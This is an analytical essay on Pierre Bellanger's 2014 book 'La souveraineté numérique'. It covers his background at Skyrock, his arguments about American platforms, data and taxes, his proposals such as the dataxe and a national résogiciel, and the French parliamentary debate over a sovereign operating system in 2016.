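# Pierre Bellanger's "La souveraineté numérique" (2014): its argument and its reception

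## Pierre Bellanger and the French debate before 2014

Pierre Bellanger, the founder of the French radio station Skyrock, published the book *La souveraineté numérique* ("Digital Sovereignty") with the Paris publisher Stock in January 2014. Digital sovereignty means a state's ability to apply its own laws and choices to the networks, software and data that its people use. Bellanger argues that France and Europe have lost this ability to the United States, and have lost jobs, data, tax revenue and political autonomy as a result. He came to the subject from business rather than from scholarship or government. He had sold services over French networks since the 1980s, and in 2008 an American company overtook the most successful of these services.

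### From free radio to Skyrock.com

Bellanger, born in 1958, was studying biology in Paris in the late 1970s when he joined the free radio movement. The French state then had a monopoly on broadcasting, and the free stations broadcast without permission until it ended. In 1986 he launched Skyrock, which grew into a national network playing mostly rap and R&B to listeners aged 13 to 24.

In the same years he began offering services by telephone and on the Minitel, a terminal that the public telephone operator supplied to French households. Minitel users could look up numbers, book trains and exchange messages well before the web existed. In 1994 Bellanger set up his first internet company as a joint venture with the operator, by then called France Télécom. His early experience of online business was therefore of a French network and French terminals, both controlled by a French company.

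In *Souveraineté numérique, une occasion manquée*, the French internet entrepreneur Tariq Krim (2023) describes that period as one of industrial strength. The Minitel ran on Transpac, a data network developed in French public research laboratories, and French manufacturers could equip fixed, mobile, satellite and undersea networks almost without foreign help. Krim concedes that the system had a weakness: it was closed, and manufacturers, standards bodies and operators fixed the pace of innovation in advance. He attributes much of what followed to French decisions. Politicians let Thomson and Alcatel fall apart without understanding that such firms held essential patents on digital media. The state and large companies handed software development to consultancies, and off-the-shelf products replaced tailor-made ones. Because Krim is a partisan of national industry, his account of French mistakes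 is especially useful in showing that American strength explains only part of the dependence that Bellanger would attack.

Bellanger responded to the web with Skyblog, a free, simple blogging service that he opened in December 2002 as a sideline to the radio station. Enormous numbers of teenagers used it, mostly to write about their friends and the things they were fans of. Columbia Journalism Review's *An influential early blogging platform logs off* reports that around a thousand protest blogs also appeared on it in 2006, when the government tried to weaken labour rights for young workers. In May 2007 Bellanger turned the service into a full social network, Skyrock.com.

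For about a year, Skyrock was far ahead of its American rivals in France. According to *Skyrock Leads French Social Networking Category* (2008), a release from the audience-measurement company Comscore, Skyrock had 11.5 million French visitors in April 2008, against 3.2 million for Facebook and 3 million for MySpace. Its lead was even wider in time spent, with 73 per cent of the time French users spent on social networks, against 12 per cent for Facebook. Comscore's analyst thought Facebook had "a steep uphill climb" before it could threaten Skyrock.

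Facebook introduced a French-language version early in 2008, and its climb past Skyrock took eight months. By December it had 12 million French visitors to Skyrock's 11 million, according to Comscore's *French Language Interface Introduction Helps Facebook Surge into Top Position* (2009). Skyrock's audience grew by 8 per cent over the year, or about 800,000 people, while Facebook's grew by nearly 10 million. Skyrock declined later, and the site closed in August 2023.

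There are two plausible explanations for this defeat, and Bellanger had a business interest in one of them. The first is that French users freely chose a foreign service over a home-grown one with a long head start, once the foreign one was available in French. This is roughly Comscore's explanation, and it gives no reason for a public remedy. The second is scale. A social network is worth more to each member the more people are on it, so a company with a large market behind it can enter a smaller one with an advantage. In June 2008 Facebook had 132 million visitors worldwide and Skyrock 21 million, according to Comscore's *Social Networking Explodes Worldwide as Sites Increase their Focus on Cultural Relevance* (2008). Both explanations fit the figures, but Bellanger had a commercial reason to prefer the second, since tighter rules for American companies, or public support for French ones,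 could have helped his own. He acquired another interest after the book when he launched Skred, a secure messaging service, in 2017, according to the author's note to his *Comment gagner une guerre perdue ?* These interests don't make him wrong, and running Skyrock.com had taught him things about networks that few French politicians knew.

Bellanger had already presented some of what he had learned in a talk at the LIFT technology conference in 2008. A blogger in the audience, steph (2008), took live notes, published in *LIFT08*, and warned that they were probably incomplete. According to these notes, Bellanger said that value was moving from bandwidth to programming code. He had made the point about code in the title of a 2003 text, *La convergence, c'est le code*. He also observed that people change their internet provider much more easily than their e-mail program or their social network,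 because the network holds their contacts and identity. He wanted Skyrock to be at the core of all its members' exchanges, on phones as well as computers, and according to the notes he called this a "social operating system".

In 2008, Bellanger's business plan was to put his own company at the centre of everybody's communications. By 2014, American companies held that position, and he was warning of the danger of a single company having it. His analysis of where power lies in a network was much the same in both years. He had reached it while his company was still doing well, so it was not a reaction to losing out to the Americans, as a cynic might suspect.

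### Why control of software is power over users

The argument depends mostly on four technical ideas. The first is the operating system, the software that runs a computer or phone, such as Windows on most office computers and Android or Apple's iOS on most phones. A messaging program on a phone can reach the microphone, address book or location sensor only through the operating system, which allows or blocks the access. The company that writes the operating system therefore decides what other companies' programs can do and what information they can collect. On the iPhone, Apple also runs the only store from which most users can install programs, so it can turn a competitor away or take a share of its sales.

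A platform, such as Google or Facebook, is a company whose online service others depend on to reach users, sell or communicate. Its power comes from how hard it is to leave. A shop that drops out of Google's results loses customers to its competitors, and a teenager who quits Facebook leaves her friends behind. No contract forces either of them to stay, but in practice both do, and they accept the platform's terms when those terms change.

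Cloud storage means keeping files on a provider's remote machines and reaching them over the internet. In *Lettre à ceux qui veulent faire tourner la France*, an essay protesting against a later French government's cloud policy, Krim (2021) recalls a sticker he saw on a speaker's computer in the 1990s, which defined the cloud as somebody else's computer. The provider can raise the price or close the account, and a judge in its country can order it to open the files.

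Encryption scrambles data so that only holders of a key can read it, which makes who holds the key a political question. If an engineering firm in Lyon stores a confidential bid with an American provider that keeps the key, an American court order is enough to make the bid readable. If only the firm has the key, the provider can hand over only scrambled text. Even then, the firm has to trust its own operating system, which could in principle have copied the bid before it was encrypted, while the engineer was writing it.

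Krim sees 2007, when Apple introduced the iPhone, as the decisive year. Mobile phones, the cloud and social networks then began to merge, and American companies came to dominate all three. This gave them control of the interface in the user's hand, the storage of data and the map of who knows whom. The iPhone also ended Europe's lead in mobile phones, one of the last fields in which its manufacturers still set standards. Skyrock.com had to compete with Facebook under these conditions.

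### The debate up to 2013

The French discussion of digital sovereignty began before Bellanger. *Bâtir et promouvoir une souveraineté numérique nationale et européenne*, a report to the National Assembly by the deputies Warsmann and Latombe (2021), dates the first French reflections to the mid-2000s and cites a 2006 article by Bernard Benhamou and Laurent Sorbier, "Souveraineté et réseaux numériques", in the review *Politique étrangère*. Diplomacy partly explains the timing. The political scientist Julien Nocetti (2023) explains in *Souveraineté numérique* that international negotiations "from Geneva to Tunis" (the two cities where a United Nations summit on the information society met in 2003 and 2005) had begun to put states back at the top of internet governance.

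The question in those years, and still around 2013 according to Nocetti, was "who controls the internet?" People who asked it often meant the network's central administration. In *Question écrite n° 57313*, a written question to the government during the parliament of 2007 to 2012, the deputy Marie-Jo Zimmermann complained that the Americans alone managed the internet worldwide, as they did satellite positioning with GPS. She noted that Europe was planning its own alternative to GPS and that a bloc of states could technically build a second internet too. Her complaint had a basis, since the body that administered internet names and addresses worked under contract to the United States Department of Commerce. But even if a country had won that dispute, its citizens' letters, photographs and contacts could still have been on the machines of a few Californian companies.

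Bellanger first used the phrase "souveraineté numérique" in 2011, in an opinion piece for the business daily *Les Échos* titled "De la souveraineté en général et de la souveraineté numérique en particulier" ("On sovereignty in general and digital sovereignty in particular"). A longer article followed in 2012 in the intellectual review *Le Débat*. Rafael Martinez's master's thesis *Une souveraineté numérique ?* (2020), the source of this chronology, treats the two essays and the book as one continuous warning. Digital services have become indispensable, so the large platforms that dominate them economically could take on extraordinary powers and call the sovereignty of states into question. The proposed remedy is a national awakening ("sursaut national") in which France takes back control of its future. Martinez also credits Bellanger with the image of countries reduced to a larder ("garde-manger")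 for hungry platforms. Nocetti (2023) lists this image, without naming an author, among the expressions of servitude that had become common in the European debate, which suggests how far Bellanger's vocabulary had spread.

According to Martinez, the term "digital sovereignty" existed earlier in English, but owes its popularity in France to Bellanger. Warsmann and Latombe, following the law professor Pauline Türk, note that people often associate the concept's appearance with his 2014 book. Given these accounts and the 2006 article, Bellanger popularised the phrase in France and gave it an economic and combative meaning, though he was not the first to think about the problem.

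His definition was loose, which was probably an advantage. Annie Blandin (2016), in *La nouvelle donne numérique*, quotes it as "the mastery of our destiny on computer networks". It doesn't specify who "we" are or mention law. Lawyers have found the term "digital sovereignty" awkward for related reasons. Sovereignty in the classical sense is supreme authority, with no superior and no equal, and a state does not lose it because its citizens use foreign software. The law professor Brunessen Bertrand made this objection in a 2021 article, reproduced in a French law reading list, DICE's *Dossier bibliographique E DELIB* (2024). She argues that the digital question mostly concerns a state's capacity to act, which it can lose while keeping its full legal authority. This distinction makes Bellanger's case easier to follow, because nearly everything he complains of is a loss of capacity.

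The French state was already acting on similar worries when the *Les Échos* piece appeared. It launched its sovereign cloud programme in 2011 (technology investor Pierre-Alexis de Vauplane, interviewed by Bertrand Leblanc-Barbedienne, *Newsletter n°41*, 2022). The programme was meant to let public bodies and companies store and process data in France, under French law. The industrial partners could not agree on a single company, and in 2012 the programme produced two competing ones: Cloudwatt, owned mainly by Orange and Thales, and Numergy, owned mainly by SFR and Bull. The state committed 75 million euros to each.

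Much of the case for spending that money rested on an American law, the Patriot Act, which Congress passed in October 2001 after the attacks of 11 September. Its section 215 let the FBI ask a secret court to order a company to produce business records or "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation, and forbade the company to tell anyone. American courts generally give more weight to whether a company controls the records than to where they are stored. A French customer of an American provider therefore had reason to doubt that keeping its files in a data centre in Ireland or the Netherlands put them out of reach. How far American orders extended to data in Europe remained disputed until 2018, when another law, the Cloud Act, settled the question for American providers in favour of the American authorities.

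Until the summer of 2013 this argument was about what the United States could lawfully do. In June of that year Edward Snowden, a former contractor of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, gave journalists a large collection of NSA documents. The first articles described two programmes. In one, the NSA used section 215 of the Patriot Act to collect the telephone records of millions of Americans. The other, Prism, mattered more to Europeans because it obtained e-mails, files and messages from companies including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple. Prism relied on section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress had added in 2008 to permit surveillance of foreigners outside the United States. French critics who spoke only of the Patriot Act had therefore focused on the wrong statute, but they were right to be suspicious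 of the companies' position.

Later disclosures showed that American agencies had also spied on European political leaders. Bertrand believes that this damaged a European outlook that had always taken the Atlantic alliance for granted. Nocetti dates the rise of the concept of digital sovereignty to the same moment, and Martinez says that the affair brought Bellanger's positions a much larger audience. The documents strongly supported his argument about data and foreign surveillance, but they had no bearing on his other claims, that the internet would destroy French jobs and drain French tax revenue. His book came out seven months after the first articles.

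## What the book argues and proposes

On the back cover of his 252-page book, Bellanger argues that globalisation has devastated the French working classes and that the internet will "devour" the middle classes. In his view, the slump of the previous five years was minor compared with the cataclysm to come. Americans control the internet and its services, through which he says France is losing jobs, data, privacy, intellectual property, prosperity, tax revenue and sovereignty. He warns that the upheaval will end the French social and economic model unless France finds an alternative, which he sets out to offer in the book.

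Bellanger explained the reasoning behind these lines to a Senate fact-finding mission on internet governance on 14 January 2014, and the transcript is in the Sénat's *L'Europe au secours de l'Internet*. He told the senators that he would present the analysis in his book, which he had just published. This settles the publication date, although a Defence Ministry library record gives 2015, probably because the library holds a later printing.

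### The reasoning, step by step

His argument to the senators ran roughly as follows:

1. The internet does not add to existing economic and social life. It replaces it.
2. A network gains value faster than it gains members, and computing keeps getting cheaper. Change therefore speeds up, and a fast network can overtake a slow one that is bigger.
3. The companies that profit most tie many services together in a closed system, which they extend from one industry to the next.
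4. These companies are American, and the internet as a whole extends American power.
5. Income, data and taxes that used to stay in France therefore leave it. The French welfare state, already weakened and in debt, cannot survive this unless it draws revenue from the networks.
6. Networks result from interests and choices, so France and Europe can choose differently.

Bellanger also called the internet a tool of emancipation and freedom. He did not blame the Americans for pursuing their interests, but he was shocked that the French did nothing to defend theirs.

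Bellanger used Metcalfe's law to show how fast networks grow. This rule of thumb holds that a network's value is proportional to the square of the number of machines it connects. Going from ten machines to eleven raises the value from 100 to 121, a gain of 21 per cent. He concluded that the internet, which millions of machines were joining every day, was growing exponentially. This is an exaggeration. In a network of *n* machines, one more adds about 2/*n* of the existing value, which is only 0.2 per cent for a thousand machines. If machines join at a steady rate, value grows with the square of time, which is far slower than exponential growth. The law also assumes that every connection is equally valuable, though most people never contact most others.

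Bellanger also cited Moore's law, that the power of computer chips doubles every eighteen months at the same cost, and what he called "Grötschel's calculation", that algorithms improve forty-three times faster than chips. The mathematician Martin Grötschel had compared how long a single production-planning problem took to solve in 1988 and in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a thousandfold improvement and better algorithms for one of about 43,000. The result is impressive but covers only one kind of problem. Both rules give reasons to expect machines to take over more work, but they have no bearing on the nationality of the machines' owners.

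### The résogiciel

Bellanger coined the word *résogiciel*, from *réseau* (network) and *logiciel* (software), to name a network of services that grows as a closed system and covers more and more of its users' needs. Its owner controls devices, services and the links between them, while a company that makes only an operating system controls a device and one that runs only a social network controls a service.

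Bellanger applied Metcalfe's law to services as well as machines, so that each service is worth the square of the number of services it is linked to. Taken literally, this makes a map service linked to nine others worth 81 and a rival with one link worth 1. Nobody can measure value this way, but the underlying point is sound, because a map with access to the user's appointments and contacts can beat a better map without it.

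Bellanger's main example was the car industry, where hundreds of thousands of French jobs were at stake. He expected people to choose a car as much for its operating system as for its bodywork and performance. Suppose a driver has an American company's maps, contacts and messages on her phone. She wants them on her dashboard too, so the carmaker installs that company's system. Her car and millions of others then send the company their position and speed, which allows it to predict traffic jams instead of reporting them late. Bellanger mentioned experiments in which such predictions improved traffic flow by up to 40 per cent. Better predictions attract more drivers, and soon the carmaker can't remove the system without losing customers. The company can then raise its price or keep the data to itself, and the carmaker has little left to sell except what Bellanger called carcasses. He saw a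 precedent in the personal computer, where IBM built the machine but depended on software licensed from Microsoft, and the value moved to Microsoft.

The same company can go on to sell insurance. It knows more than the driver's insurer about how she behaves, on the road and elsewhere, so it can offer careful people a lower price. The old insurer is left with the careless ones and has to charge them more. Bellanger expected the same in banking, health, education and leisure. He even thought a company able to predict and steer traffic would end up controlling road signals and perhaps town planning. With each new industry, the company gains more data, and its customers have one more service to lose if they leave.

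Knowledge of customers is a real advantage, but Bellanger passed over a bank's need for capital and a licence, which a French or European regulator can refuse. He also told the senators that a small, fast network can overtake a big one, which is a reason to doubt that large networks are unbeatable. Skyrock.com lost a large lead in France to Facebook in 2008.

The philosopher Michel Serres, whom the mission heard before Bellanger, expected the tech giants to fall quickly. He thought that IBM no longer mattered, that Microsoft was close to irrelevance, and that Google would face a revolt if it abused its position. He was badly wrong about Microsoft, which is far larger now than in 2014. It kept its business customers as they moved from office programs on their own computers to its cloud, much as one would expect from Bellanger's account of linked services.

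### How jobs, data and taxes leave

Bellanger told the senators that the internet destroys four jobs for each one it creates, and that only a tenth of the new jobs are skilled. He gave no source for either figure. His example of a supermarket cashier is more useful. He said that a cashier costs 18,000 euros a year, and that this is also the price of a machine to replace her. The owner of a résogiciel can rent the machine out cheaply because it expects to make up the difference from the data the machine collects. The supermarket saves money, and the cashier loses her job. Part of her former wages goes abroad as rent, along with data on what customers buy.

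Users consent, at least formally, to the transfer of their personal data. Bellanger said that a person who ticks "I agree" without thinking, because the service is "cool", gives up freedoms that took centuries to win. If something goes wrong, he argued, the only recourse is a Californian judge. He added that American legal protections do not cover foreigners outside American territory, so a French person has as much protection before an American judge as "a herring in international waters". The comparison is unfair to American courts, which do hear foreigners' lawsuits against companies, but it was close to the truth about the surveillance rules that Snowden had exposed.

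Companies can lose intellectual property through everyday online tools. Bellanger pointed out that people were using online translation services for documents about industrial processes, and online mail services to prepare international negotiations. An engineer who pastes a description of a new process into a translation site sends it to a foreign company's server, where the company can read it and American intelligence may be able to obtain it. Bellanger showed that this was a risk, but he named no French firm that had lost an invention this way.

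France loses tax revenue because tax on profits depends largely on where a company has a taxable presence. If a restaurant in Nantes buys an advertisement from an American company's Irish subsidiary, most of the profit isn't taxable in France, even though the customers and the data are French. Others besides Bellanger made this complaint. In an earlier hearing of the same mission, the senator Jean Bizet, who described himself as a liberal, said that the largest internet companies managed to pay almost no tax in France.

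Bellanger argues that sovereignty is lost last, as a result of the other losses. He asked what taxes are for if the state can no longer guarantee the secrecy of its citizens' letters. A state that can't protect people loses part of its claim to tax them, and with less revenue it protects them less well.

### Four measures

Bellanger asked the senators for a right of ownership over personal data, a duty to keep European data on servers in Europe, a tax on data that leave Europe, and a national résogiciel. The sovereign operating system and the Commissariat à la souveraineté numérique, a public body to oversee it, became central to the debate about his ideas in 2016, but they were not among these requests.

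Bellanger said that the law at the time regulated the use of personal data but treated them as *res nullius*, the Roman law term for things without an owner. He argued that a French statute could make each person the owner of his or her data, as an author owns a book. Companies would have to stop what he called pillage and write new software that respected the owners' rights, which would create work for French and European programmers. The state would need to pay for little beyond courts and enforcement.

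The mission's rapporteur, Catherine Morin-Desailly, asked whether a property right in personal data only looked like a good idea. French law treats personal data as inseparable from the person, she said, and a property right might encourage people to sell them. Bellanger replied that data were already merchandise, and that rules could develop like those for blood products. The comparison weakens his proposal, because in France people may give blood but not sell it. Blood law is therefore a model for a right that nobody can trade away, which is nearly the opposite of ownership. An ordinary owner could transfer all their data to a company by ticking "I agree", which would give the company a stronger legal claim to the data than it had before.

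Ownership is also hard to assign when data concern several people, as in an address book or a group photograph. Bellanger soon changed his mind on this point. At an Assemblée nationale hearing in the 2014–15 session, he said that the usual treatment of personal data as self-contained items was a trap because data form a network. This view moved him toward the collective ownership he advocated in 2019.

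His second measure would require companies to store and process European data on servers in Europe. American companies would have to build or rent data centres there, and their customers would presumably pay for them. The benefit would be recourse to a European court. Morin-Desailly objected that the Patriot Act allowed American authorities to capture European data from American soil. Bellanger agreed, and blamed a concession by Europe that he said it should now revise. He thus conceded that a server's location gives little protection while an American company controls it. A week later Bernard Benhamou, who co-wrote the 2006 article on sovereignty and digital networks, warned the mission that new barriers could "balkanise" the internet into closed national spaces, as in China and Iran. He was not replying to Bellanger, but his warning applies to both this measure and the tax.

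Bellanger called the tax the "dataxe". Companies would pay it on personal data that they took out of Europe, and the proceeds would support the European social model. He had already suggested it to Nicolas Colin and Pierre Collin, whom the economy minister had asked for a report on taxing the digital economy. According to a deputy's written question in the Assemblée nationale, they proposed a simpler charge for each user whom a company systematically tracks in France. Companies with few users would be exempt, and the rate would depend on how well a company protected personal freedoms. Unlike the dataxe, this charge would not require checks at the border.

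Morin-Desailly asked how the authorities could find personal data in outgoing traffic without reading it. Bellanger answered that data would travel in standardised envelopes, with a label outside and the contents hidden. A digital customs service, the "digidouane", would count the envelopes but never open them. But a company that wants to avoid the tax has an incentive to mislabel its envelopes, and officers can't prove it has done so without opening them. If officers may open some, the state is inspecting private messages. Bellanger's two measures also conflict, because there would be little left to tax if European data had to stay on European servers.

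Bellanger suggested that telephone operators form an alliance with other companies, with state support, to create the national résogiciel. He did not tell the senators which companies he had in mind, how much it would cost, how much of that the state would pay or why the public would use it. It would presumably have needed its own operating system, because he used "operating system" and "résogiciel" almost interchangeably in his example of the car. When a "sovereign OS" became a public proposal, the engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer complained in *OS souverain* that it still had no proper specification.

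Bellanger thought that rules hindered such an alliance. He said net neutrality, the principle that operators carry all traffic alike, prevented them from building their own résogiciels. He overstated this, since the European Union adopted binding neutrality rules only in 2015. Competition law was a more serious obstacle. He complained that when six telephone operators tried to create a joint electronic wallet, it was ruled an illegal cartel, and an alliance of French operators could have met the same objection.

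### Dependence, automation and a French alternative

Dependence on foreign e-mail providers threatens a country's sovereignty in ways that dependence on foreign oil does not. France imports nearly all its oil and is still considered sovereign. It can buy from many sellers, and none of them can read its letters or take back oil already delivered. A foreign e-mail provider can read its customers' messages and cut off access to those they have already received, and its own government can order it to do so. In August 2025 the United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, and he lost many digital services overnight, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*.

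The law professor Brunessen Bertrand distinguishes between legal authority and capacity. By that distinction, the loss Bellanger describes is one of capacity, and his remedies assume that the legal authority remains. He told the senators that a French law on data ownership would immediately change the whole digital economy. A country that can pass and enforce such a law is still legally sovereign and has chosen not to act. The definition of sovereignty that Blandin quotes, "mastery of our destiny", covers both authority and capacity, which lets Bellanger move from a loss of one to a loss of the other. His argument is stronger if it claims only that a state becomes less able to enforce its laws as foreign companies become harder to replace.

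The claim about jobs has a bigger gap. At 18,000 euros, the supermarket's machine pays for itself in about a year, leaving aside maintenance, even if the shop buys it at full price. A French manufacturer's machine would therefore eliminate the cashier's job just as surely. The cheap rental that data make possible speeds up the change but does not cause it. Others complained about job losses without mentioning America. Méta-média (2014), a review of media trends from the public broadcaster France Télévisions, reported that critics accused technology of destroying the middle classes through automation.

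Ownership does affect who gains. France could more easily tax the profits from a French machine and spend the money on the cashier's retraining or pension. More of the well-paid work of designing such machines would also be in France. On the back cover Bellanger writes that the internet siphons off "our jobs", which suggests that they move to California, but most of the jobs that automation destroys don't move to another country. He seems to have separated automation from ownership more clearly in a lecture in April 2015. According to the summary by IHEDN (2015), the French institute for national defence studies, he first described gains in productivity and value across almost the whole economy, and then his worry about an American monopoly.

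A national résogiciel would also have to replace cashiers, or supermarkets would rent cheaper machines from its competitors. It would collect the same data and have the same interest in keeping customers. Customers could sue it in a French court, which is an improvement, but they would still be locked in. Laurent Sorbier, Benhamou's co-author, told the mission a week after Bellanger that companies were a threat as well as states, so the problem was one of economic and social regulation as well as sovereignty. His point would also apply to a French company in Google's position.

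The national system also seems unlikely to have attracted users. Facebook had about 1.2 billion monthly users at the end of 2013, and France had about 66 million inhabitants. Even if all of them had joined a French rival, Facebook would still have been more than 300 times as valuable by Metcalfe's law. China had built large services of its own, but it had a far bigger population and kept several American competitors out. Bellanger did not propose a ban on American services, nor a rule requiring them to exchange messages with French ones. Such a rule would have let a newcomer share the value of the existing network. The obvious alternative was a European network. With about 500 million people, it would have been worth more than fifty times as much as a French one by the same law. Bellanger, who told the senators that a camel is a horse designed by a committee, preferred to start at national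 level.

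## How the press, politicians and engineers responded, 2014 to 2016

Reviews of *La souveraineté numérique* from 2014 are hard to find online, so the overall press response is unclear. Politicians' reactions are better documented. At Bellanger's Senate hearing in January 2014, the Green senator André Gattolin agreed with most of what he heard. According to the Senate transcript, he thought that free online services came at a high price for creators and manufacturers. He said he had suggested a property right in personal data eight years earlier, and later a French champion in video games, but nobody had listened. Another senator, Philippe Leroy, was warier, saying that people associate the internet so closely with freedom that any regulation calls for caution.

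Bellanger also told the senators about a deputy who hardly ever heard voters at street markets mention digital sovereignty. Bellanger replied that voters didn't mention shale gas either, unless they lived near it. This is a fair reply about a public danger, because voters can benefit from a law they never asked for. It is a weak reply about a product such as an operating system, which is useless if nobody installs it.

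### Montebourg's plan and the defence lecture

In May 2014 Arnaud Montebourg, the minister for the economy, industry and digital affairs, suggested creating a French operating system. *Un système d'exploitation français pour la souveraineté numérique* (2016), a collective article on the free-software site LinuxFr, traces his plan to Bellanger's idea of a French résogiciel. The plan's scope makes this plausible. According to *Système d'exploitation "made in france"* (2014), by the LinuxFr user octane, the system would run in cars and connected objects, protect data and support services such as a search engine. Cars were also Bellanger's main example.

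The system would also be free software, whose code anyone may read, change and redistribute. This did not persuade octane, who expected a company to collect an enormous sum of public money, as with the sovereign cloud, and recalled a French antivirus project that kept changing its name. The joke was about the French state's record in computing, and it came from a community that disliked Microsoft and Google.

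Montebourg consulted professionals in the sector about the plan. In June 2014 the Green deputy Isabelle Attard asked him in writing about these consultations (*Question n° 57051*). She favoured software development in France but did not want a French system to repeat the problems of closed software. Montebourg left the government that August. Attard renewed her question twice, and it lapsed unanswered when the parliament's term ended in 2017.

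The defence institute IHEDN invited Bellanger to give one of its Monday lectures, at the École militaire in Paris on 13 April 2015. According to the library summary of the recording, Bellanger's *Enjeux et moyens de notre souveraineté numérique* (2015), he added a military argument to his economic one. He warned that people could add or remove information maliciously, and that a reader could infer the contents of one document from others. A few travel bookings and a supplier's invoices, for example, might reveal where a regiment is going. Bellanger recommended encrypting information that several organisations share. Many in the audience asked about the dangers to civil liberties. The invitation shows that the institute considered the subject relevant to defence, but not that the armed forces wanted a French résogiciel.

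### The amendments of January 2016

Bellanger's ideas became law, in a much reduced form, through a bill "for a digital Republic". Axelle Lemaire, the secretary of state for digital affairs, presented it to the Assemblée nationale in the winter of 2015–16. Two Socialist deputies, Delphine Batho and Laurent Grandguillaume, tabled an amendment requiring the government to report to parliament, within three months of the law's promulgation, on whether to create a Commissariat à la souveraineté numérique under the prime minister. The report would also set out how the Commissariat could establish a sovereign operating system and encryption protocols.

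The explanatory statement of *Amendement n° CL129* (Batho and Grandguillaume, 2016) begins with the war on terrorism. The deputies also cite a recent ruling of the European Court of Justice, which they read as proof that companies were exploiting Europeans' personal data illegally. They then quote a passage from Bellanger's book, misspelling his name, in which digital sovereignty means "continuing the Republic and its rights in the dimension of digital networks". This definition includes law and rights, which are missing from his better-known phrase about the mastery of our destiny on computer networks. The deputies also use that phrase, without quotation marks, at the end of their statement.

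Batho told the law committee on 13 January that, before asking for a report, she had tabled an amendment empowering the government to create the Commissariat by ordinance, a decree with the force of law. It was inadmissible because under the constitution only the government can request such powers. The rapporteur, Luc Belot, invoked the committee's own rule against requests for reports. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2016), Lemaire asked whether the chairman's absence allowed her to break that rule, then supported the request for a report.

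Lemaire wanted serious work on digital sovereignty across all ministries, but she thought a sovereign operating system would be ineffective. The Socialist deputy Anne-Yvonne Le Dain liked the idea of a report but not of a new administration. She warned against a digital Maginot line, a reference to the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. Philippe Gosselin, on the right, said there was no Republic without digital sovereignty. The committee adopted the amendment.

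Patrice Martin-Lalande then withdrew a similar amendment, which he and thirteen colleagues, mostly on the right, had signed. One of them was Marie-Jo Zimmermann, who had complained years earlier about American management of the internet. The amendment would have required a report within six months on a Commissariat that would create a sovereign operating system "for everyone's use". It also relied more heavily on Bellanger. *Amendement n° CL116* (Martin-Lalande, Daubresse and colleagues, 2016) calls the operating system the key to sovereignty and credits his "enlightening" work with demonstrating that such a system would restore the state's control over the application of its laws.

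Bellanger had not demonstrated this to the Senate in 2014. He had argued that power comes from linking devices, services and data under one owner. By that reasoning, a sovereign operating system without popular services would have changed little. People who used Google's maps, mail and search on a French phone operating system would still have sent Google most of the data it wanted.

The committee rejected a third proposal without debate. In *Amendement n° CL122*, Batho and Grandguillaume (2016) proposed requiring any organisation that processes French citizens' data to have its legal and tax domicile in France. Their one-line written justification called the text self-explanatory and did not mention Bellanger. In committee, Batho argued that a company creating value from French citizens' data should naturally be based in France for tax. The proposal went far beyond Bellanger's dataxe, a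 charge on data leaving Europe. Read literally, it would have made a Lisbon hotel liable for tax in France if it took a booking from a French guest. In a companion amendment, Batho sought to apply French data-protection law to all French citizens' data, wherever a company processed them. Lemaire replied for the government that the coming European regulation would be based on territory, not nationality, an objection that also applies to CL122.

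The committee also discussed a legal status for data that Bellanger would later defend as the "sovereign commons". Martin-Lalande proposed an amendment requesting a report on it. He argued that an address book contains information about people who have not agreed to share it, so such data belong to everyone they concern and no one person should be able to sell them. Lemaire found the term "sovereign commons" confusing because it mixed a commons, which is open to all, with sovereignty over personal data. Like Morin-Desailly in the Senate, she was wary of individual ownership because owners can sell. Batho then spoke of an "indivisible network of data", which was close to what Bellanger had told an Assemblée hearing in the 2014–15 session. Martin-Lalande withdrew the amendment, but the deputies had examined the question more closely than they did the operating system.

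In the full chamber on 19 January, Batho gave the most precise description so far of the operating system. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (2016) records that she imagined an open and democratic system built on the Linux kernel, the free core that Android also uses, supporting a collaborative range of free software that citizens and companies could trust. Pierre Morel-A-L'Huissier, on the right, backed the Commissariat as a way to enforce French law online, especially against terrorist recruitment, and the chamber kept the article.

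The law of 7 October 2016 kept the request for a report on a Commissariat (article 29) but no longer mentioned an operating system or encryption protocols. The report was due by early January 2017. It is unclear whether the government delivered it, and no Commissariat was created.

In the Assemblée nationale, Batho had also fought for a less conspicuous amendment to the same bill, the *Projet de loi pour une République numérique*, which would have required public bodies to give priority to free software when they bought or developed computer systems. Lemaire thought that this requirement might be unconstitutional because it restricted the freedom of business, and she accepted only the verb "encourage", which Martin-Lalande called legally feeble. The free-software association April campaigned for priority in the Senate too. Its *Priorité au logiciel libre dans le secteur public* (2016) argued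 that only such a policy could secure the administration's technological independence. The final law kept "encourage". Priority would have needed no new institution or operating system, and it would have given French software firms a large customer.

### Ridicule and objections

Journalists paid far more attention to the operating system than to the Commissariat. L'Express' *Delphine Batho defends the creation of a “sovereign OS” … and Internet despair* (2016) presented it as a French "Windows" and a gift to online mockers, but explained that the amendment provided only for a report. *Le Monde*, according to the LinuxFr article, recalled Lemaire's disbelief, and deputies from both the majority and the opposition called the idea a mistake or ridiculous. The technology site 01net covered the hilarity on Twitter. *Le Point* ran one of the few favourable pieces, in which a deputy complained that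 people had misunderstood her project. These articles were about one proposal, two years after the book, so they are not a verdict on Bellanger's analysis.

The most thorough criticism came from Stéphane Bortzmeyer, an engineer who specialises in the domain name system. He overstated the vote when he wrote that deputies had approved the principle of creating an operating system, but his objections in *Un OS souverain, c’est quoi, et ça mène à quoi ?* (2016) apply to the idea whether or not a report came first.

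Bortzmeyer first pointed out that the deputies had not specified what they meant by "operating system". The term can mean the kernel, which deals directly with the hardware, or the complete package that comes on a new computer, with its libraries and basic applications. He assumed they meant the complete package, since ordinary people would have to use it, and called the task colossal. He thought that only a company the size of Microsoft or the thousands of volunteers and firms behind free software could write so much code, and that a Commissariat would never have the budget.

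At a later Assemblée nationale hearing, a witness cited a university study that put the cost of the system at about 800 million euros, or 12 euros per French person, and judged the investment uneconomic. He disagreed, because companies already spend 2,000 to 5,000 euros a year on each computer workstation. Once the system is written, though, somebody must repair its faults for decades and persuade other companies to adapt their programs to it.

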